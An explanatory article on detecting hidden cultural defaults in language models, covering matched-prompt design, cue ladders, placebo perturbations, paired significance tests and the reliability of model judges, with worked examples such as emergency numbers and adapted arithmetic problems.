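# Testing language models for hidden cultural defaults with matched prompts

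## What a cultural default is

People often ask language models questions without saying where they live. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what colour a pumpkin is. They asked in Japanese for a one-word answer, and GPT-4o answered "orange". When they asked for the colour of a pumpkin in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct because the ordinary pumpkin there, the kabocha, has green skin. The orange pumpkin is the North American kind that people carve for Halloween. GPT-4o could give the Japanese answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

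The answer "Orange" exposes a cultural default, which is the cultural setting a model assumes when the prompt (the text a user types in) does not give one. "Assumes" here refers only to a regularity in the answers, whether or not the program holds a belief about the user. Two one-word answers from one model are only an anecdote. Stronger evidence comes from tests that put hundreds or thousands of such questions to many models.

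People also carry defaults from one language into another. Veselovsky and colleagues present the pumpkin example as the reverse of a human habit, writing that Japanese speakers of English frequently call pumpkins green. That claim is less certain than it sounds, since Matsuki (2018), in *Conceptual Representation in Bilinguals*, offers the green pumpkin as a hypothetical illustration of a "semantic accent", a bilingual's use of a word under the influence of its translation. Semantic accents themselves are better supported. Matsuki, Hino and Jared (2020), in *Understanding semantic accents in Japanese–English bilinguals*, found that bilinguals tied features specific to one culture to words of the other language more strongly than monolinguals did. How those ties changed depended more on immersion in the second culture than on skill in the second language.

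### Knowledge, defaults and stated values

Cultural knowledge is what a model can say about a place when someone asks about it. For example, the question "What number do people in Spain dial in an emergency?" tests whether a model knows that the answer is 112.

A model's cultural default shows in how it answers a question that names no place, such as "What is the emergency number?" asked in Spanish. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model answered 911, which works in Mexico and the United States but is wrong for Spain.

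A stated value position is the view a model gives when someone asks for it directly, with a question such as "Should grown children take their elderly parents into their own home?" Opinion surveys in many countries include questions like this, and researchers have also put survey questions to models.

A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish knowledge from defaults in terms of capability (whether the model can answer) and propensity (which answer it gives by default). A model may be able to state a country's rules correctly and still give a user there the American rule, in which case its knowledge doesn't help that user.

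Models can fail to use what they know about a country even when the prompt names it. *The Culture Within* (2026) used prompts that named the country, and compared models' multiple-choice answers about documented behaviour there with their free writing. When a model had answered an item correctly in multiple-choice format, its free writing fully matched the documented behaviour in 64.7% of cases for Llama, 69.3% for Gemma and 81.1% for Qwen (model families from Meta, Google and Alibaba). *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found a similar gap for gender. Models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but skewed towards men when they generated media content in local languages. The skew was significant in Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili and American English, so such a default need not come from a poor understanding of foreign cultures.

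### Why a missing country forces an assumption

Speakers leave out what they take to be obvious, a point Mor-Lan and colleagues trace to the philosopher Paul Grice. For example, someone in Lyon who asks when the tax year ends does not add "in France", because the listeners are in France too. A model does not share a setting with its user, so it has only the words of the question unless the software around it passes on a location.

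That makes the tax question underspecified, meaning that its correct answer depends on a country or culture it does not name. A model can give one country's answer, list several, or decline to answer without more information. GPT-4o refused 64% of the questions about the user's likely home city when Veselovsky and colleagues gave it no cultural context, but any direct answer has to assume a country or culture.

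A line of probability makes the structure clearer:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(country | question) × P(answer | question, country)

The sum runs over all the countries that the asker might have in mind. The right-hand factor is knowledge: how likely the model is to give a certain answer once the country is settled. The left-hand factor is the default: how much weight each country gets when the question leaves it open. (This is bookkeeping for a model's outputs. Nothing inside the model need work this way.)

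Suppose a model is asked in Spanish for the emergency number, and it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the user being in Mexico, 0.3 to the United States and 0.3 to Spain (these figures are invented). Suppose it has also learned the correct emergency number for each country. Then 911, which Mexico and the United States both use, has a probability of 0.7, and 112 has 0.3. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will answer 911 every time, and users in Spain will get the wrong number even though the model has learned the right one.

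Adding "in Spain" to the question raises the weight on Spain to 1 and drops the other countries to 0, so the answer is 112. The question now tests the model's knowledge and no longer reveals which country it assumes by default. Mor-Lan and colleagues say that this kind of prompt acts as an oracle because it resolves the ambiguity for the model. The same holds for values. A good answer to "What do people in Japan think about divorce?" demonstrates knowledge of Japanese opinion, but it doesn't show which country's attitudes will influence the model's advice to a user who mentions no country.

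An answer can show a model's cultural default only where countries differ. If a model answers a question in Indonesian by giving 21 as the drinking age, it might be using the American rule or the Indonesian one, since both countries set the age at 21.

A model's default can also resemble its own, sometimes inaccurate, picture of a country more closely than the country itself. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate how acceptable people find 150 everyday scenarios. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. The models estimated ratings for 90 named societies, then rated the same scenarios with no society named. For three models, the ratings with no society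 named were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. When the researchers compared those ratings with actual survey results from the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model.

The American tilt in this test is slight. On a scale five points wide, the unlabelled ratings were 0.11 to 0.20 points from the American profile and 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average of all societies. These distances are small because the same models understated the differences between societies, which were on average less than half as large as those in the surveys.

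The default is not always American. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, asked several models for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions without giving any hint about the user. The replies drew disproportionately on East and South Asia, with Japanese and Indian references the most frequent. This may be partly because the study looked for overt cultural content, which would include a kimono but probably not a pair of jeans. Even so, the result is a reason not to assign a model a single nationality, since its default depends on the type of question.

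### How training could produce defaults

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, text prediction, the model processes an enormous collection of text split into short pieces called tokens. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model trained only this way is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses, and often on human ratings of its answers. This produces an instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, which follows requests.

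Text prediction can produce defaults without anyone intending them. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) suggests that terms such as "income tax" or "constitutional right" may often appear near American institutions in English text, which makes those institutions the likelier continuation when a question names no country. Grice's point also applies to the training text, since an American who writes "call 911" has no reason to add "in the United States". If text about other countries names the country more often, as an English article on Japanese food usually does, then a model would learn Japanese facts as facts about Japan, but American facts as facts with no country attached. That would explain the pumpkin, though it remains a conjecture.

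Instruction tuning could add defaults of its own, because the people who write and rate the sample answers have ideas about what a helpful reply looks like. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, in sizes from 4 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave both versions the same three worked examples, simple questions with no cultural content, so that the base models would not score lower just for using the wrong format. In every model family, the tuned version gave American answers to non-English questions more often than the base version did. But tuning also tended to make the models treat countries that share a language more evenly.

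Their explanation for this odd pair of results is that tuning rewards inclusive answers. A tuned model lists more options, so no single Spanish-speaking country dominates, and the extra option is very often the American one. When asked in Korean for the user's international phone code, one model gave +82 for Korea, but also +1 for the United States and +81 for Japan. Across models, the increase in the number of answers correlated strongly with the increase in American bias (a correlation of 0.95). Some of that correlation may come from the measure, which counts a reply as American whenever it includes the American answer, so longer lists are more likely to count. The finding shows that tuning makes America a more frequent point of reference. This is a milder fault than replacing the local answer, because a Korean user still sees +82 first.

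### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Almost all of this research uses countries as proxies for cultures. Pawar and colleagues match each culture to one country because their lists of names and cultural facts are organized by country, and they acknowledge that cultural identities often cross borders.

Treating a country as a single culture causes no problems for questions about emergency numbers or tax years, because states set them. It works less well for breakfasts, weddings or the care of elderly parents. Veselovsky and colleagues define culture as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a specific group of people, and a country contains many such groups. A test with one correct answer per country will usually use the majority's custom, so a model that accurately describes a minority's custom is marked wrong. Such a test also suits migrants and their children badly. Pawar and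 colleagues point out that a person may have a name from one culture and an upbringing in another, or may come from a family with several cultures. An answer key that assigns each person one country can't show which festival food a model should suggest to someone who keeps two sets of festivals.

Language is an even looser stand-in for culture. French is an official language in 29 countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues count the United States as a Spanish-speaking country because it has well over a million native Spanish speakers, and for a Spanish speaker in Los Angeles, 911 is the correct emergency number.

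### Job applications under different names

The method behind these tests is older than language models. Researchers could not determine whether employers discriminate by comparing real applicants, because employers see information about applicants that is missing from researchers' data. So they sent out fictitious applications and varied the name, an approach with British forerunners from around 1970. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a name like Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, they had to be the cause of the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan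 picked distinctive names from birth records, asked 30 people in Chicago about each, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not perceive that way. They also concede that a name only suggests race, and that some employers may not have noticed it. Pawar and colleagues, who put names into prompts, cite this experiment as a precedent, and their method has a similar limitation, since a name may have no effect as a signal or may suggest more than the experimenter intended. An employer should treat Emily and Lakisha alike, so any gap is a fault, but a language model should give users in Madrid and Mexico City different emergency numbers. Whoever builds a test for cultural defaults therefore has to decide beforehand whether the right answer should change between prompts.

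## Building prompts that differ in one cultural detail

A prompt might begin, "Emily is buying cupcakes at Kroger for her son's birthday party. She buys 3 boxes, and each box holds 12 cupcakes." If it ends with "How many cupcakes does she buy?", the answer is 36. The answer should still be 36 when a researcher moves the party to Brazil by changing Emily to Mariana and Kroger, an American supermarket chain, to Pão de Açúcar, a Brazilian one. If the prompt ends instead with "A guest has collapsed. Which number should she call for an ambulance?", the move to Brazil should change the answer from 911 to 192.

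A perturbation is a controlled change of one detail in a prompt while the rest stays the same. The cupcake question is an invariance test, in which the correct answer should stay the same after the perturbation, while the ambulance question is an adaptation test, in which it should change. A model that answers 911 for both women fails the adaptation test, although its answers would look consistent to someone who expected no change.

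Researchers have to decide what the model should do before they run the test. Suppose they skip this step and ask for a party menu, and the model suggests hot dogs to Emily and coxinhas (Brazilian chicken croquettes) to Mariana. One reader could call this helpful and another could call it a stereotype. If the model suggests hot dogs to both women, someone could object to the American default. Because any result can be faulted, the test can't separate a good model from a bad one.

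Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, avoided most of this trouble by testing units of measurement, which are standard within most countries. An American user should get a temperature in Fahrenheit and a French user in Celsius. They left the United Kingdom out of the questions about distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units, which leaves no single correct answer.

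### Origins in software testing

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. One solution, metamorphic testing, is to check how two outputs relate. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that the program's answer for −0.7 is the negative of its answer for 0.7.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, made a similar comparison with language software. They took 1,000 online comments containing "he" or "she" from each of four collections, and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. They chose pronouns because a search for comments with particular names would have tilted the sample towards the cultures and groups that those names suggest. One model then scored each comment for toxicity, from 0 to 1. Their measure for a single name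 is an average:

sensitivity to name n = average over all comments x of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]

Here f(x) is the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) is its score with the name n in place of the pronoun. If names made no difference, the result would be zero. In comments from Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The score of a single sentence could vary much more with the name. For example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

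Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledged that a name should sometimes affect the result. Comparing a man to Hitler should produce a different sentiment score from comparing him to Gandhi. They argued that averages over many comments would still reveal a systematic bias, but their method had no separate category for cases where the answer should change.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. The toolkit borrows from metamorphic testing and requires the tester to state an expectation for each test. In an invariance test, the prediction should stay the same after a change. When they swapped place names in tweets to airlines, for example, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the cases. In a directional expectation test, the prediction should change in a stated way, or at least not move in the wrong direction. For example, "How many people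 are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but if the tester changes England to Turkey in the second question only, a duplicate detector should stop matching them. An adaptation test is a directional expectation test in which the tester also knows the correct new answer.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that CheckList's perturbation tests check the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct. A model that counts 34 cupcakes for Emily and 34 brigadeiros (Brazilian chocolate sweets) for Mariana passes an invariance test even if 34 is wrong, so a test of arithmetic also needs the correct total.

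### One prompt, step by step

*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes each step in adapting arithmetic problems to six countries. The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level word problems in English. The party prompt can go through the same steps.

The researcher first chooses the task and writes down the expected answers. Here, the answer to the first question is 36 in both versions, and the answers to the second are 911 and 192. The researcher then marks the cultural details, which in the party prompt are Emily, Kroger and both mentions of cupcakes. The numbers stay the same, and so does the birthday party, since both countries have birthday parties.

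Cultural details are hard to mark accurately. Karim and colleagues examined 200 problems by hand, then gave GPT-4o seven worked examples and had it mark all 1,319. It found no cultural details in 121 of them, which left 1,198. Two of the researchers then checked 130 random problems. One judged the marking free of mistakes in 73.8% of them, the other in 79.2%. The team revised the instructions, ran GPT-4o over the whole set again and corrected the remaining errors they found by hand.

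Each marked detail is then replaced with a typed placeholder, a blank labelled with the kind of thing that belongs in it. The party prompt becomes "{woman's name} is buying {boxed party food} at {supermarket} for her son's birthday party. She buys 3 boxes, and each box holds 12 {boxed party food}." The label is "woman's name" rather than "name" because "her" and "she" remain in the text. Karim and colleagues ended up with 54 types of placeholder, ranging from personal names, which appeared in 87.1% of the problems, to kinds of tea.

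For each culture, the researcher fills a dictionary with suitable entries:

| Placeholder | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| woman's name | Emily, Megan | Mariana, Juliana |
| boxed party food | cupcakes, cookies | brigadeiros, beijinhos |
| supermarket | Kroger, Safeway | Pão de Açúcar, Zaffari |

Karim and colleagues gathered their entries by hand from web searches, Wikipedia, national websites and blogs. They wrote a mapping for each problem so that every mention of an item gets the same replacement. Without a mapping, a program that picks entries at random might have Mariana buy brigadeiros and then open the boxes to find beijinhos (coconut sweets).

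With the mapping, the Brazilian version reads: "Mariana is buying brigadeiros at Pão de Açúcar for her son's birthday party. She buys 3 boxes, and each box holds 12 brigadeiros." Three details have changed, so if the model's answer changes too, the researcher can't tell which detail was responsible. Matched prompts differ only in the changed detail, so the researcher also needs versions that change only the name, only the food or only the shop.

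Other languages can complicate the substitution. For *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote templates in 13 languages and worded the Turkish ones so that any name would fit. In Turkish, the endings attached to a noun vary with its vowels, so a name that suits one sentence can make another ungrammatical.

Finally, people who know the culture need to check whether the prompt reads naturally and whether its details suggest the intended country. Zhao and colleagues had 15 native speakers, including speakers of Mexican and European Spanish, review their templates. Karim and colleagues checked their prompts themselves, but claim first-hand knowledge of only one of their six countries, Pakistan.

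Miao and colleagues tested their cues more directly. They recruited people who had lived in the target country for at least five of the previous 15 years and had them answer the user as the chatbot. Their answers used the expected units in 91.2% of cases. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had first removed annotators whose answers were mostly wrong. The rate for Brazil was only 76.5%, which Miao and colleagues attribute to confusion with Portuguese or Spanish culture. That could explain mistakes about currency, but not about distance or temperature, since Portugal and Spain also use metric units.

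### The ladder of cues

A test of defaults usually needs more than two versions of a prompt. Researchers order the versions by how strongly each one points to a culture. The first is a neutral prompt with no intended cultural cue. The next versions contain implicit cues, which suggest a culture without naming it, and the last contains an explicit cue, which names the culture or country. Each version below would continue with the ambulance question.

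| Condition | Opening of the prompt |
|---|---|
| No cue | A woman is buying snacks at a supermarket |
| One implicit cue | Mariana is buying snacks at a supermarket |
| Several implicit cues | Mariana is buying brigadeiros at Pão de Açúcar |
| Explicit cue | A woman in Brazil is buying snacks at a supermarket |

The neutral prompt shows the model's default answer, and the explicit prompt shows whether the model can give the Brazilian number. Comparing the neutral prompt with one that has a single implicit cue shows whether one cue changes the answer, and adding more cues shows whether they increase the effect. The explicit–implicit gap is the difference in performance between prompts that name the culture and prompts that only imply it.

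Zhao and colleagues used three levels, asking for a short text about "a person", about someone with a typical name such as Juan, or about a person from a named country. Miao and colleagues used six. The lowest was the bare question with a picture, and the second was a conversation with vague wording such as "an online platform" wherever a cue could go. The next three had one cue, two cues, and two cues followed by the rest of the conversation. For a French user, the cues might be the shop Fnac.com and a phone number in the French format. The highest level was the vague conversation with "I am from France" added to its first message.

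The one-cue conversation stops as soon as the French cue appears, so it differs from the vague conversation in length as well as in cultural detail. For the more subjective questions, such as whether 6 PM is afternoon or evening, Miao and colleagues therefore measured the effect of cues by comparing the vague conversation with the complete two-cue version, which differs only in the filled slots. They also asked models separately where the user came from. This distinguishes a model that misses a cue from one that recognises the country but still answers in the wrong units, a failure they found often.

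### How a swap goes wrong

In one GSM8K problem, Lisa sells three and a half boxes of chocolate bars and Peter sells four and a half. Together they sell 64 bars, and the problem is to find how many are in a box. In the Pakistani version by Karim and colleagues, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell 64 Sai bhaji in boxes instead. Sai bhaji is a cooked dish of spinach, lentils and vegetables, so it doesn't come in countable pieces. The answer is still 8 to a box, but the story no longer makes sense. If a model gets this version wrong, the cause could be the strange story rather than unfamiliarity with Pakistan.

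The mistake came from the placeholder "food items", which covered both a chocolate bar and a stew. The Pakistani dictionary had a separate type for pastries and desserts, which included barfi and ladoo, sweets that shops sell by the box. A narrower label on the blank would have prevented the mistake. The food label appears in 11.2% of the problems, and a cooked dish may fit well in many of them, so this example doesn't discredit the whole set.

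The swap also changed more than the food and the country. It replaced Lisa and Peter, a woman and a man without surnames, with Momna and Yusra, two women's names that come with surnames. In a Moldovan version of another problem, Amalia became Aleksandr, but mowing the lawn still "took her 4 hours". Human writers make similar mistakes. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes people who were supposed to change only the gender in a sentence but also changed Spielberg to Jenkins, although a surname doesn't indicate gender.

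Changing a name can alter several things at once. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that South Indian names often indicate caste, and that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany. A researcher who swaps one German name for one Indian name may therefore be measuring class or gender. Using several names per culture reduces the influence of any single name's associations, but not of associations that all the chosen names share.

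Some replacements alter the problem itself. In one GSM8K problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip, and the solver must infer that the couple need two plane tickets. In the Pakistani version, a man gives his brother-in-law a trip for Eid, and models counted only one ticket. Karim and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand an unfamiliar family term. But the swap also made it less clear that the giver is travelling, which an anniversary trip for a wife implies and a holiday gift to a brother-in-law does not. The models did overlook a less obvious clue, the problem's later reference to the travellers as "they".

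Unchanged parts of a prompt can also carry cultural details. A Haitian version of a problem about filling a swimming pool gives the price in gourdes, the Haitian currency, but keeps the pool's measurements in feet. It also keeps the number in the price, so 10 American cents per cubic foot becomes a tenth of a gourde, which is worth less than a tenth of a cent. In the party prompt, changing Emily to Mariana but keeping Kroger suggests a woman with a Brazilian name who lives in the United States and should therefore call 911. Changing only the name would make the ambulance question an invariance test, and a researcher who had written 192 in the answer key would mark the correct answer wrong.

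### Can a prompt be neutral?

The simplest way to build a neutral prompt is to leave the country out, as Eriksson and colleagues did when they asked models to rate everyday behaviour without naming a society. This removes the explicit cue, but the prompt's language can still act as one. Zhao and colleagues found that when they gave Llama 3 neutral prompts in Chinese or Turkish, a large share of the cultural items in its replies came from China or Turkey. Miao and colleagues kept their main test in English to separate cultural reasoning from skill in different languages, though they acknowledge that using English introduces its own assumptions. When they translated a small set of conversations, the language alone made the user's country almost trivial to identify.

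The situation in a prompt can carry cultural cues too. Miao and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write their conversation scaffolds (the shared text with blanks for cues) and instructed it to keep them free of any particular culture. They call the scaffolds only relatively neutral, because the text may have inherited the model's biases. A model with an American default might choose errands, shops or ways of addressing a stranger that are most common in America. Researchers who use such a scaffold to look for defaults in other models may find some that came from the scaffold.

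Removing every specific detail makes a prompt less natural. People who have bought a thermometer online usually name the shop rather than say "an online platform". Drawing on work by Blodgett and colleagues, *Critical Perspectives* (2023) lists unnatural text among the pitfalls of paired test sentences. It also lists markedness, the tendency to mention some traits and leave others unsaid. Writers often specify that a man is gay but seldom that he is straight, so "young straight man" is a less ordinary phrase than "young gay man". If English-language writers leave the United States unsaid in the same way, "a person" may already suggest an American.

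A completely neutral prompt probably can't exist, since any text has a language and a subject that are more common in some places than in others. This is a fairly small problem when researchers compare prompts that differ only in their cultural cue. The rest of the wording is the same, so a difference in the answers still reflects the cue, although a Brazilian cue may have less effect in wording that already sounds American. The problem is bigger when researchers use the prompt with no cultural cue to measure a model's default, because no comparison cancels out the effect of the wording. They have measured the default for one wording in one language, and can find out how far it extends only by having different people write several neutral versions and checking whether the answer stays the same.

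## Scoring answers and ruling out chance

Suppose a researcher asks a model many times what someone might eat for breakfast. One version of the prompt has no cultural cue, one has an American cue and one has a Japanese cue. The researcher sorts the answers into three categories (the figures are invented):

| Prompt | Toast | Rice | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| US cue | 72% | 4% | 24% |
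| Japanese cue | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The neutral answers look American. To measure the resemblance, the researcher takes the difference in each category, ignores minus signs, adds the differences and halves the total:

distance = ½ × Σ |share without a cue − share with the cue|

This gives half of 2 + 6 + 4 percentage points, or 0.06, for the US cue and half of 50 + 55 + 5, or 0.55, for the Japanese cue. The distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one set into the other, so 0 means that the two sets have the same shares and 1 means that they have no category in common. The sum is halved because each changed answer lowers one category's share and raises another's.

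A neutral answer may resemble the American one only because the American one is close to the average for all countries. Eriksson and colleagues tested this explanation for the American default in their study of everyday norms. They ranked the models' ratings for 90 societies by how close each was to the average of the others. The United States ranked between 40th and 81st, so it was not especially typical. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches to the unlabelled ratings, which suggests that the default reflects wealthy English-speaking countries more generally.

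Researchers can also measure the distance between the cued answers themselves. Miao and colleagues did this for their more subjective questions, comparing answers between countries. The answers diverged more as they added cues. This shows that the models responded to the cues, but identifying a default requires a comparison with the neutral prompt.

### Right and wrong answers in pairs

Arithmetic problems have correct answers, so a researcher can mark each one right or wrong before and after a cultural swap. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

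| | Swapped version right | Swapped version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 860 | 40 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 80 |

The model gets 90% of the originals right and 88% of the swapped versions. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 940 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, because they don't favour either version. If the swap made no difference, each of the other 60 pairs would be equally likely to favour the original or the swapped version, so there should be about 30 of each. The test statistic measures how far the real split is from an even one:

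(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1% of the time (a p-value of 0.01). A test that treated the two versions as unrelated sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.15, and the researcher would probably dismiss the same gap as noise. Pairing helps because it compares each problem with its matched version, so differences in difficulty between problems don't obscure the gap.

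The effect here is two percentage points. A small p-value doesn't make it large, because with enough pairs even a tenth of a point would be statistically significant.

### Repeated answers, several names and many tests

A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce toast once and rice the next time. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) therefore collected up to 20 answers to each questionnaire item. That still leaves a lot of noise. In the breakfast example, two batches of 20 answers to the same neutral prompt would be about 0.15 apart on average. With 1,000 answers in each batch, the distance would fall to about 0.02. In a small test, noise alone could therefore explain a distance of 0.06 from the American answers, but not a distance of 0.55 from the Japanese answers.

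Tests in languages other than English may need more repetitions. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that models answered less consistently than repeated samples of people from the World Values Survey, especially in other languages. When the possible answers form a short fixed list, a researcher can skip sampling and read the probability that the model assigns to each answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does this with a five-point rating scale, which gives the whole distribution in one step.

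Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether the result depends on the name chosen as the cue, because a thousand answers to prompts about Mariana are still evidence about only one name. Pawar and colleagues used 30 first names per country, half male and half female. With a design like this, the number of names matters more than the number of answers in estimating the uncertainty of a result.

Eriksson and colleagues had a similar problem, because their 150 scenarios involved only 15 behaviours. They found that models were better at telling which societies accepted a behaviour when people tended to see it as vulgar. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between accuracy and perceived vulgarity was 0.51. To see how much this depended on the particular behaviours, they used a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many new samples drawn from the existing data. When they drew whole behaviours, the 95%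 interval ran from 0.08 to 0.65, so the relationship was probably real, but its strength was very uncertain.

Running many tests also raises the risk that some will look significant by chance. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) applied McNemar's test to arithmetic problems adapted to five cultures, with six models and five styles of prompt, for a total of 150 comparisons. Even if culture made no difference anywhere, we would expect seven or eight of them to have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00033 here. The invented result above, with a p-value of 0.01, would no longer count as significant. The correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as these do, because they all use versions of the same 1,319 problems.

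Researchers can also reduce the number of tests by committing to a few predictions in advance. Eriksson and colleagues explored their data from GPT-5, publicly registered two predictions, and then confirmed both in three other models. Their finding about an American default is exploratory because it was not one of those predictions, but it appeared in all four models, which makes a fluke less likely.

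### Placebo perturbations

These precautions can show that a change in the prompt affected the answers, but not that the cultural meaning of the change caused the effect. Models also react to changes that should not matter. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had models assess cover letters and found that their apparent cultural preferences shifted with the number of points on the rating scale, a request to explain the rating, and trivial changes to the role the model was told to play.

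A placebo perturbation is a change to a prompt that has no cultural meaning, used to measure how much answers vary anyway. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) gave four models both cultural cues and irrelevant ones, such as a favourite planet or a house number. They used two datasets in which culture should matter and two in which it should not, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not GPT-4, varied significantly with both kinds of cue on both kinds of dataset. For those three models, a change in the answers after a cultural cue was not enough to show that the model had responded to the culture. All four models are now old, so a new test needs its own placebo.

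Suppose changing Emily to Mariana alters 9% of a model's answers, and changing Emily to Megan, another American name, alters 7%. Most of the Brazilian name's apparent effect then comes from changing the name at all. But if the changes for Megan have no consistent direction, while nearly all the changes for Mariana are towards Brazil, the cultural effect is larger than the two-point gap.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude rate how polite or offensive texts were. Some prompts gave the model a gender, race, age, occupation and education. Placebo prompts gave it a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, something it enjoyed and a favourite colour. One baseline prompt used the same sentence frame but described "a person of any gender, any race, any age", so that it had as many sentences as the prompts with a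 profile. They reported notable influences of gender, race and age, which earlier studies had not found.

Placebos are hard to keep free of culture. Schäfer and colleagues used Western zodiac signs and house numbers that included 13, which many people in Western countries consider unlucky. Using several placebos makes it easier to notice when one has an effect of its own.

### A test on metaphors

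Not every kind of answer can be sorted into categories such as "toast" and "rice". In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) tested whether the metaphors a model writes when the prompt names no culture resemble those it writes for the United States. They had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompts named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no culture. They collected 20 answers for each combination, for a total of 600 metaphors, all in English.

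A second model converted each metaphor into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chang and colleagues averaged the embeddings in each group. For each concept, they measured how far the no-culture average was from the American average and compared that with how far it was from each of the other four averages, for 20 comparisons in total.

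The researchers used a permutation test to rule out chance. For example, to compare the United States with India, such a test shuffles the labels "US" and "India" among the 40 metaphors, recalculates the difference between the two distances, and repeats this many times. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

In six of the 20 comparisons, the metaphors with no culture named were significantly closer to the American ones than to the other country's: time against India and Brazil, death against China, India and Brazil, and freedom against India. In two, they were significantly closer to the other country's, Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom. The other 12 comparisons, including all four for family, showed no significant difference.

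Chang and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests. With 20 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025. Four results have p-values below 0.001 and would certainly pass. All four point towards the United States, and three concern death. Both results that point away from the United States would fail, so the evidence that the default varies in direction is weaker than the evidence that it is sometimes American.

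Repetition in the Indian and Chinese answers could also explain the results for death. In 17 of the 20 Indian answers, the model used the same image of a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it, and most of the Chinese answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. A general metaphor will probably be far from any such fixed image, whether or not the metaphor is American. Chang and colleagues also didn't check whether the American metaphors were simply the most typical, a check that Eriksson and colleagues did make for norms. Chang and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one model and one wording of the prompt.

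### How reliable are model judges?

Most tests sort free-text answers into categories before counting them. When there are thousands of answers in many languages, researchers often use a language model, called a model judge, to label them, then check a sample of the labels by hand.

The reported agreement is high. Pawar and colleagues checked their judge against 300 replies labelled by two PhD students and found it 95% accurate at detecting whether a reply presumed a particular culture. Mor-Lan and colleagues found 92% agreement on 80 judgments from LocQA, their set of questions that name no country. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reported that its judge was 98% accurate at identifying the countries in 264 replies to questions from CROQ, the paper's set of open cultural questions.

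With only 80 judgments checked, an observed agreement of 92% is compatible with a true rate of about 85% to 96%. A poor judge can also have a high agreement rate. If only 5% of replies presume a given culture, a judge that always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time without detecting any of them. Researchers can reveal this problem by reporting how many of the real cases the judge caught.

The judge's mistakes distort the results more when they all go in one direction than when they are scattered. On average, the models in LocQA gave the American answer to non-English questions 24 percentage points more often than the overlap between countries' answers would predict. If the judge was wrong in 8% of cases and every mistake inflated this figure, the true excess would still be about 16 points. Errors of that size could therefore explain a difference of a few points between two models,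 but not the overall finding.

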